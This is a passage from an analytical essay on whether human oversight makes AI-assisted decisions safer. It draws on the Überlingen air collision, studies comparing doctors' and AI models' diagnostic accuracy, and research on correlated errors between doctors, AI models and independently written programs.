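Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These systems coordinate their instructions with each other but work independently of controllers.

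The Boeing's captain followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The controller believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent because other radio messages came at the same time, and nobody in the control room noticed an audible alarm. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

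Either TCAS or the controller could probably have prevented the collision without the other. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required distance, but it might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would then have been about 1,100 feet below it.

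The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory regulations and the staffing in Zurich.

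These findings fit Perrow's account of separate faults that combine faster than anyone can understand them. They also fit the Berkeley group's emphasis on management, since a second controller at his desk or a consistent manual might have prevented the accident. Überlingen shows how a second safeguard can add a new kind of failure, but it doesn't show that the accident was inevitable.

The Zurich case also shows why engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of safeguards that share a cause of failure. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, independently of each other, they fail together once in a million. But if one emergency in 10,000 happens during maintenance that disables both, they fail together at least a hundred times as often. In Zurich, one night of technical work removed both the visual warning and the direct telephone lines.

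The BFU's first recommendation was that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller gives the opposite instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as describing the system as "a last line of defence" for which the only correct response is to obey. This rule offers little guidance on whether a doctor should obey a diagnostic program, because TCAS has only one task and coordinates both aircraft, which a controller's instruction to one crew does not do.

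Clearer rules do not remove the problem completely either. According to a summary of a Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, two aircraft converged near Bern in 2011, and one crew followed TCAS at first and then the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Does anyone promise perfection?

Supporters of human oversight could accept all this and object that nobody promised an arrangement without errors. Few people make that promise explicitly, but many treat a human check as if it were enough to establish safety.

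According to Advisory Board (2026), the AMA and the ACP want AI to stay in a supporting role and expect this to "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm". No trial has shown that a supporting role ensures either. In the trials with written cases, doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. When Utah's licensing board called its prescription pilot unsafe, the state replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not require evidence that this oversight catches errors.

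The expectation also affects individual doctors. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), whose warning about an almost superhuman burden Johns Hopkins Medicine reported, object to expecting error-free judgement from physicians who use AI. To meet that standard, a doctor would have to reject every wrong recommendation and accept every right one. This is the threshold problem again, because the more readily she overrides the AI, the more of its correct answers she will reject. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on health care quality, adds that clinicians may check AI output less carefully because hospitals introduce the tools to save them effort.

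The lack of a guarantee is not a reason to keep a worse arrangement. Suppose a clinic makes 300 errors in 1,000 cases, and no arrangement could prevent 200 of them. A better arrangement could still remove up to 100 errors, a third of the total.

Irreducible error also rules out only the strictest guarantee, that a process will never make an error. Whether anyone can prove a weaker guarantee is a separate mathematical and practical question. In the meantime, a clinic that expects 200 errors can prepare for them, for instance by booking follow-up appointments for patients it has sent home and telling them which symptoms mean they should return sooner.

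## Who is wrong more often, and on which cases

Some errors are unavoidable, but one assessor can make far fewer avoidable errors than another. In several prominent comparisons from 2025 and 2026, AI systems named the right diagnosis more often than doctors did, sometimes by a wide margin. Many of the cases were much harder than a doctor's usual work, so the doctors' scores are a poor guide to how often they err in practice, which other research has tried to measure directly.

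### How often doctors are wrong

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports a review of 347 hospital patients' records, done after their diagnoses had become clear. The review found diagnostic errors in 52 patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 19%). More than half of the errors involved infections or cardiovascular disease. In one case, a patient's thinking had worsened over the two weeks since a fall. A brain scan after the fall had suggested possible dementia, and the emergency team decided against another.

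Error rates differ between specialties. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites rates of 2–5% in radiology and pathology, where doctors interpret images or tissue, and up to 15% in fields such as family, internal and emergency medicine. But the error rate across all cases can be low even when a large share of the people with a disease are missed. In the MASAI trial, screening without AI missed about a quarter of the known cancers, but those misses affected fewer than two in every thousand women screened.

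The differences between diseases are even larger. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* reports miss rates of 2.2% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses. Chest pain makes almost any doctor think of the heart, but a spinal abscess is rare and can begin as back pain, which is usually harmless.

National totals are much less certain. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. For a set of dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of people who get each disease by the share misdiagnosed and the share of those seriously harmed, then extended the result to other diseases. Errors in these shares carry over into the total. For example, if 100,000 people get a disease, doctors misdiagnose 20% of them and half of those are seriously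 harmed, the total is 10,000, but it drops to 2,500 if the true shares are 10% and 25%.

Other published totals vary so widely that they cannot all be counts of the same thing. *Framing diagnostic error* quotes estimates of 40,000 to 4 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States, but also Newman-Toker's estimate that errors affect 7 million patients a year in emergency departments alone. *Challenges and Solutions* applies an error rate of 5–20% to all 1.3 billion American health care visits and arrives at 65 to 260 million.

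How often doctors are found to be wrong depends partly on how an error is defined. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, defines an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. This leaves out diagnoses that nobody could have made at the time. Tests that compare doctors with AI usually count every wrong answer, including the unavoidable ones. A doctor could therefore have a much higher error rate in such a test than in a review of her patients' records, even if her judgement were equally good in both.

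Doctors also disagree about the same case. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had estimated the probability of a disease in five written cases, before and after a test result. An expert panel had derived reference probabilities from published research. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024. However, 553 people with different training will naturally vary more than one model does. The result shows that a patient's estimate depends heavily on which clinician she sees, but not that any one clinician is inconsistent.

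### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur's team also compared doctors and AI on 76 real patients, selected at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used the text of each patient's records at three stages: triage, when staff decide how urgently a new arrival needs care; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care.

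At each stage, two experienced internal medicine doctors and o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often the lists from each doctor and from o1 included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

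| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% (51 of 76) | 55% (42) | 50% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% (55) | 62% (47) | 53% (40) |
| Admission | 82% (62) | 79% (60) | 70% (53) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. At the third, when patients were on their way to a ward, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients, while the better doctor was ahead of the other doctor by seven.

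Random selection prevented anyone from choosing cases that suited the AI, and the hospital's private records were unlikely to be in its training data. But two doctors are a small sample, and neither was an emergency specialist. The two raters also gave the same score only 54% of the time. Because the scale had several steps, they may still have often agreed on whether an answer was broadly right.

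The claims became more modest before publication. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported "superhuman" abilities in every experiment. The version published in *Science* dropped that word from the title and reported that the newer models had not clearly improved on older ones in every test.

### Puzzles from a medical journal

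The other major comparisons use case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each one, an expert doctor receives a patient's history and early test results, reasons towards a diagnosis, and then learns the answer. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the cases as diagnostic puzzles that generally end with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

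In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 such cases. In an earlier study of 302 cases, 20 specialists in internal medicine who could look things up did so 24% of the time. The two sets of cases were not identical, and another language model marked o3's answers, agreeing with doctors' marking 86% of the time. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a gap of 36 percentage points.

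Results also depend on what counts as a right answer. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of these conferences, its first suggestion was correct in 52%. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its list in 78%, and the list contained at least something helpful in 98%. Any of these figures could accurately be called the model's success rate, but only the 52% is comparable with o3's 60%.

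In these tests the AI receives all the facts at once, which rarely happens in a clinic. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's work on health AI, said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft therefore turned 304 of the conferences into cases that unfold in steps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that the doctor or AI system being assessed decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

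Microsoft's own entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They propose diagnoses, criticise each other's suggestions and consider whether each test is worth its cost. *Science* published the peer-reviewed results in October 2026, including those for a second set of 325 patients admitted from a hospital's emergency department. The figures come from *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

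| Cases | AI system | General doctors with references | General doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 22% |
| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | no figure reported |

The claim of "four times more accurate" holds only against doctors who could not look anything up. On the journal cases, the system did 2.3 times as well as doctors who had references, and on the emergency admissions it did 1.7 times as well. The second figure is more relevant to most hospitals, and it is still a large advantage.

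### What the doctors were not allowed to do

In Microsoft's earlier version of the test, 21 British and American generalists had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. They got 19.9% right, compared with 85% for the AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the 2026 results, doctors with references scored 14 percentage points higher on the journal cases than those without. Banning references had therefore made the AI's lead look larger than it would be in practice, but the AI still led by 47 points when doctors could use them.

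But references don't replace specialists. A family doctor who suspects a rare blood disease will rightly refer the patient to a haematologist, but the test gives her no credit unless she names the disease herself. The scores show that the AI knows more medicine than a single generalist, but a hospital would want to know whether it does better than the group of doctors who would normally handle the case.

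The results also depend on which cases are chosen. Journal editors pick conferences that will interest other doctors, so ordinary pneumonia rarely appears among them. *DALPHIN* (2026), which compares AI assistants with pathologists on 300 cases, includes only those that can be diagnosed from routinely stained slides. This makes the answers easier to check, but it leaves out patients for whom a pathologist would need another test or more of the medical history.

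Published cases may also have been in a model's training data, so the model could repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Brodeur's team checked for this by comparing journal cases from before and after o1-preview's main training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were new, too few to rule out some effect of memorization. Memorization can't explain all the results, though, because o1 also did better than the two doctors on the private emergency records.

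None of these comparisons included a live examination. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that Microsoft used simulations rather than real consultations. Brodeur's team gave the doctors and the AI only text, without the sound of a patient's distress or the images that doctors routinely use. A clinician had already examined each patient and recorded the findings, so the AI benefited from that clinician's observations, while the doctors being tested could not examine patients themselves, which they normally do well.

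All the models are now old by the field's standards. Smartmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, a Czech news report, notes that Microsoft's system used GPT-5 and that the study left out recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Microsoft says it got similar results with GPT-5.5.

Newer models have widened the lead dramatically on some tasks. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the five cases from the treatment trial in *Nature Medicine*. Its median score was 89%, more than double that of GPT-4 or of doctors with or without GPT-4, although longer answers may account for some of the difference. Even with that caveat, the earlier tie between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it is weak evidence about newer models.

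On other tasks, a newer model hardly improved on an older one. In six unpublished diagnostic cases, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4. o1-preview's estimated lead over doctors with ordinary resources was about 20 points, but with so few cases the interval ran from slightly below zero to 41.

### Do better diagnoses help patients?

Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that a better diagnostic process does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it arrives in time, changes what somebody does and leads to a treatment that works.

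In the emergency cases, the AI's benefit could depend heavily on timing. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor, but by admission the difference was two. If the doctor would have diagnosed most of those nine within hours anyway, the AI's benefit is the time saved, which is very valuable for a stroke or a severe infection but may make no difference for a slow-growing tumour. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency staff are often more concerned with how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient than with the exact diagnosis.

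Scores for reasoning are an even less direct measure of outcomes. In another of Brodeur's experiments, doctors and AI models explained their thinking at four points in each of 20 virtual cases, and other doctors marked the explanations out of ten. o1-preview got full marks for 78 of its 80 explanations, while senior doctors got full marks for 28 of 80. The researchers also measured what share of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each participant listed at the start of 18 of these cases. But here o1-preview's median of 92% was not significantly higher than that of senior doctors or trainees, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

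A similar problem affects the comparison of o3 with experts' published discussions. The team built CaBot, a system based on o3 with access to medical literature, and asked five doctors to judge its discussions alongside the experts'. The doctors misidentified or could not identify the author in 46 of 62 attempts, and they rated CaBot favourably. The ratings covered the overall quality of the diagnoses, their justification, the citations and how well the text engaged learners. These criteria suit a teaching exercise, but a persuasive discussion can reach the wrong diagnosis.

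Ranji's objection is a reason to test AI on patients and record what happens to them. It does not show that doctors are better, because their reasoning could also fail to improve outcomes. Diagnostic accuracy still matters, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis has little chance of the right treatment. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to start a study within a few months in which patients will communicate with the system directly, and researchers will compare its results with doctors' independent assessments. That would address the complaint that the system has never dealt with a real patient, but the comparison would measure agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes.

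### Which mistakes do more harm

An assessor can make fewer errors and still do more harm. Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor makes 30 errors, 3 of them serious, and an AI system makes 20, 4 of them serious. The AI is more accurate, but a hospital that cares mainly about preventing deaths and disabilities might prefer the doctor.

The harm from doctors' errors varies widely. Of the 52 hospital patients with a diagnostic error in the record review, 9 suffered no harm, 8 minor harm, 30 moderate harm and 5 major harm. National figures for emergency departments suggest that a smaller share of errors cause serious harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7% of visits involve an error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm, or about one for every nineteen errors. For British primary care, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm* reports an estimate of 35.6 cases of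 significant avoidable harm per 100,000 patients each year. Diagnostic errors account for around 60% of these, or about 21 cases.

There is no comparable breakdown for AI systems working alone with patients. The headline percentages from Microsoft's study treat all wrong diagnoses alike, so a missed heart attack counts the same as a confusion between two mild skin conditions. The count of cannot-miss diagnoses is a closer measure of severity, and it did not differ significantly between o1-preview and doctors. In the earlier treatment trial, graders found potential for severe harm about equally often in answers with GPT-4 and without it. These results give no good reason to think that AI makes more dangerous mistakes than doctors do, but they also don't establish that AI, though more accurate overall, makes fewer of the most serious mistakes.

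False alarms can also do harm, but some benchmarks hardly penalise them. In the set of tasks used for o3 and CaBot, a testing plan gets full marks if it includes every test the hospital actually ordered, even if it also includes others. An AI that ordered every available test would score well, while its patients would undergo needless biopsies and radiation. Microsoft's benchmark is better because it also adds up the cost of the tests. The company reports that one version of its system reached 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of the approaches it was compared with. But cost is only a rough stand-in for harm, since a cheap test can lead to risky ones.

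### How the answer changes with the case

AI has its clearest advantage on difficult cases that somebody has already described in writing. A generalist may see a rare disease once in a career, whereas a language model has learned from descriptions of thousands of diseases. CaBot, running on a newer model, GPT-5.4, was also tested on referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses had remained unexplained after extensive investigation. It named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them (64%).

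That figure combines two groups. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients, and CaBot was right in 13 of those cases. For the other 46, specialists had only suggested a diagnosis from the records, and CaBot matched their suggestion in 33. The first result is better evidence of accuracy. Getting half right is still impressive, because earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose these patients, but no doctors took the same test for comparison.

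AI's advantage is smaller when the case depends on an image. o3 did worse on images than on text, and in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone found about as many breast cancers as two radiologists. The advantage is also smaller when a doctor has plenty of information, as at admission in Boston. When the important fact is a limp or a hesitant answer that nobody has recorded, we can't tell from these studies who would do better, because neither the doctors nor the AI had the chance to notice it.

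An AI system can make fewer errors than experts when predicting future behaviour, as in the New York bail study, but still be wrong too often for some uses. These predictions therefore need a separate comparison.

The largest gap in the evidence is in ordinary complaints. Family doctors and their colleagues in England hold an estimated 340 million consultations a year, about 85% of all contacts between doctors and patients in the National Health Service. Most of these patients don't have a rare disease, and an AI's success with puzzling cases from medical journals does not show how often it would wrongly suspect one.

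Suppose 100,000 people visit their doctors with back pain and 10 have a spinal abscess. At the miss rate of 62.1%, doctors would find about four. An AI that found nine would be much better for those patients, but if it also flagged 2% of the others, it would send about 2,000 people without an abscess for scans. Whether finding five more abscesses would justify those scans depends on the cost, the delay for other patients and how many of the five would otherwise be paralysed. A hospital could estimate all of these, but it would first need to measure how often the AI raises false alarms for people with ordinary back pain.

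## Whether experts and AI make the same mistakes

A doctor can improve on a more accurate AI system if the two make mistakes on different cases, because she will sometimes be right where it is wrong. If they make mistakes on the same cases, she can't correct any of its errors. Error rates don't show how much their mistakes overlap, since a doctor and an AI system that are each right 90% of the time may share all their errors or none.

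### Counting the shared errors

Suppose an expert and an AI system each answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases. The expert is wrong in 100 and the AI in 80. If their errors are independent, the AI is wrong in 8% of cases whether or not the expert is wrong. Both are therefore wrong in 8 cases, only the expert in 92, and only the AI in 72.

Their errors are correlated if both are wrong more often than that. The general formula is:

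share of cases in which both are wrong = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the two error rates, 0.10 and 0.08, and *r* is the correlation between the errors. If *r* is 0.3, the expert and the AI are both wrong in about 32 cases in 1,000 (0.008 + 0.3 × 0.081).

| Overlap | Both wrong | Only expert wrong | Only AI wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*r* about −0.10) | 0 | 100 | 80 | 820 |
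| Independent (*r* = 0) | 8 | 92 | 72 | 828 |
| Correlated (*r* = 0.3) | 32 | 68 | 48 | 852 |
| Greatest possible (*r* about 0.88) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 900 |

Shared errors are the dangerous ones because a hospital that asks for a second look only when the doctor and the AI disagree will never recheck them. If both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they give the same answer. Even if a third reader settled every disagreement correctly, 8, 32 or 80 errors would remain, depending on how much the doctor's errors overlap with the AI's. With 80 errors, the hospital would do no better than if it had used the AI alone.

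Agreement also becomes less reassuring as the errors of the expert and the AI overlap more. If their errors are independent, they agree in 836 cases and are wrong in about 1% of those. With a correlation of 0.3, they agree in 884 cases and are wrong in 3.6% of those. With the greatest overlap, they agree in 980 cases and are wrong in 8.2% of those, slightly more than the AI's own error rate. A clinic therefore has little reason to feel safe just because its doctors nearly always agree with its AI.

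*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines "opportunity" as the cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right, and "risk" as the reverse. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the opportunity from 72 cases to 48, so the expert could correct at most 48 of the AI's errors. It also reduces the risk from 92 cases to 68. Less overlap in errors means more disagreements of both kinds, so it helps only if somebody can tell whether the expert or the AI is right.

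### Hard cases and borrowed answers

Errors can overlap even when the expert and the AI never see each other's answers, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are blurred scans and 900 are clear. The expert is wrong on 64 of the blurred scans and 36 of the clear ones, and the AI is wrong on 48 and 32. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 31 blurred scans and one clear one, or 32 in all, the same as with a correlation of 0.3.

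Giving the expert or the AI different information might reduce this kind of overlap, but having them judge separately cannot. When a scan is blurred, a doctor who examines the patient has other evidence to use. Some apparent overlap may also come from errors in the reference standard. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong, a doctor and an AI that both gave the right one will be marked wrong and will seem to have made the same mistake.

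Errors also overlap when one judge sees the other's answer. In the example with independent errors, an expert who sees the AI's answer might adopt it in half of the cases where they differ. She would then correct 46 of the 92 errors that only she made, but adopt 36 of the 72 that only the AI made. Her errors would fall from 100 to 90, but the number she shares with the AI would rise from 8 to 44, making her much less useful as a check on it.

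Because her overall accuracy doesn't show this change, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measures people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In the example, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% where the AI is right and falls from 90% to 45% where it is wrong. Experts can also influence the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 repeated the diagnoses of doctors whose answers it had already received.

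People who treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident if they and the AI rely on some of the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake, known as correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has even odds of having an infection, and the doctor's opinion and the AI's would each raise those odds fourfold. If the opinions are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both depend entirely on the same laboratory result, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, and a doctor who believes the higher figure has counted that result twice.

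### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. Some proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. As with the air traffic safeguards in Zurich, the benefit depends on how often the programs fail together.

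In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran them all on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

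Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average the programs failed on about 700 inputs per million. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check both possibilities. The shared faults examined in the early analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked them up in the same classroom. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

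Voting still made the system much safer. Groups of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. But an engineer who knew the programs' individual failure rates and assumed they failed independently would have expected about one failure in a million.

### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student-written programs were small and casually developed, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the test. Their own experiment had found very few identical faults.

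In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than the programs in earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The newer UCLA experiment had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested whether its programs failed independently. Their best evidence is a later NASA-led study in which one of the critics took part. It tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and the failures were again not independent.

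Some of the criticism still stands, because students wrote the programs in all these experiments and the programs were short. Professionals might share fewer faults, or more if they have all learned the same habits. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested. Independence is also hard to establish for the systems that most need it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare.

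Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. He thought that only similar wrong answers should count, because different ones would not make the voting system produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result when one is needed has also failed.

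Two different wrong answers are generally less dangerous than two identical ones if it is safe to stop when the answers differ. A Swedish railway system ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, and a stopped train is usually safe. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a diagnosis can often order another test, so the same is true in medicine, except when the patient needs treatment immediately.

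### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the same kind of entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous.

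Voting by three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but few groups were close to that average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The others must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single program. If two of the three programs share a fault, they can outvote the correct one. An engineer can reasonably expect a randomly chosen group to do better than one program, but cannot be sure that a particular group will.

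### Doctors and five language models

The closest medical counterpart to these experiments is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025). The study used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees diagnose written cases. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses. The researchers then asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses in each case. The models, all long since superseded, were Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4.

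To combine the answers, a computer program first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. It gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It then multiplied the points by a weight reflecting the accuracy of the doctors or the model, and added up the results. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia, a blood clot and asthma, and a model lists a blood clot, heart failure and pneumonia. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia 1.33, so the clot comes first even though the doctor ranked pneumonia higher. The team used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to measure accuracy.

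One doctor combined with one model was more accurate than either alone, a result called complementarity. This held even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. Adding a doctor improved accuracy most for the weakest model and least for the strongest. Replacing one doctor in a group with one of the two best models also improved the group's accuracy.

Combining only AI models did not improve the first choice over Claude 3 Opus alone. In *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, Claude 3 Opus put the right diagnosis first in 48.7% of cases, and all five models together did so in 48.2%. However, the models' combined list of five diagnoses included the right one in 71.8% of cases, compared with 65.0% for Claude 3 Opus's list.

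The doctors helped because they often listed the right diagnosis when a model had missed it. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual doctors had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than two wrong models were. Wrong answers therefore tended to be spread across different diagnoses, while right answers collected points from several sources.

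*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the study, attributes the collectives' accuracy to people and AI making "systematically different errors that cancel each other out". This is slightly overstated, because cases that were hard for the models tended to be hard for doctors too. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in at most 38% of those that a model had missed.

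The published percentages imply that a doctor and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is roughly 0.3, and it is about the same between the doctor and the weakest model. In about 10% of cases, the doctor listed the right diagnosis and the best model did not. Errors can therefore overlap more than they would by chance and still leave many that a second opinion could correct.

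### How far the medical result extends

The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so very ordinary complaints are probably under-represented. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. The comparison of lists also favours the models, because they had to give five diagnoses while a doctor could stop after one. Doctors would have appeared to miss fewer diagnoses if they had also been asked for five. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the platform, but others could test the method on any set of cases with separate answers from doctors and models.

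The doctors never saw the models' answers. A computer combined the two sets of answers afterwards, which kept the doctors' errors from becoming more like the models'. The study is good evidence for collecting opinions separately and combining them by a fixed rule. It does not show that a doctor would do as well if she saw a model's list before deciding for herself. In the trials with GPT-4, doctors who could consult the model did not clearly outperform it.

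The benefit of adding a doctor may also have shrunk as models improved. The strongest of the five models gained least from a doctor's help, and newer models diagnose written cases much more accurately. They may now find many of the diagnoses in that 10%, but only a new comparison on the same cases would show how many they still miss.

### How correlation limits the gain

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a second judge can improve accuracy. They added visual noise to 4,800 pictures of everyday things, such as cars and bears, to make them harder to recognise. People and image-recognition programs said what each picture showed and how confident they were. On some pictures, nearly all the people were wrong but few of the programs were, and on others the opposite happened.

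In the team's model, a judge gives each possible answer a confidence score, and the right answer tends to score higher. The judge's strength is the size of that advantage relative to the random variation in the scores. For two equally good judges:

strength of the pair = strength of one judge × √(2 / (1 + *c*))

Here *c* is the correlation between the two judges' scores among cases with the same right answer. If *c* is 0, the pair is 41% stronger than one judge, and if *c* is 1, the second judge adds nothing.

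The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. A person and a program of equal ability would, by the formula, be about 20% stronger together than either alone, while two people would gain only 8%. These correlations concern confidence scores, so they cannot be used directly in the earlier formula for shared errors. Ordinary people identifying bears are also a poor substitute for radiologists, but the result explains why a mixed pair can beat two judges of the same kind.

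A large difference in ability can cancel this advantage. With a correlation of 0.4, a judge only 40% as strong as the other adds nothing in the model, even with the best possible weighting. With a correlation of 0.7, the same is true of a judge 70% as strong. In the experiment, pairing a person with Alexnet, one of the weaker programs, did not always beat pairing two people. The same calculation applies to experts as AI improves. The further they fall behind, the more their judgements must differ from the AI's to be worth adding.

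Combining two judges is most promising when their performance is negatively correlated, so that one tends to do well when the other does badly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can then find strategies that improve results on average, even without knowing exactly how good each source of information is. In Zöller's study, the correlation between doctors and models was positive, at least in which diagnoses they missed.

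### Do better models share more mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a hospital that used one AI to check another, to save the expense of experts, could miss errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

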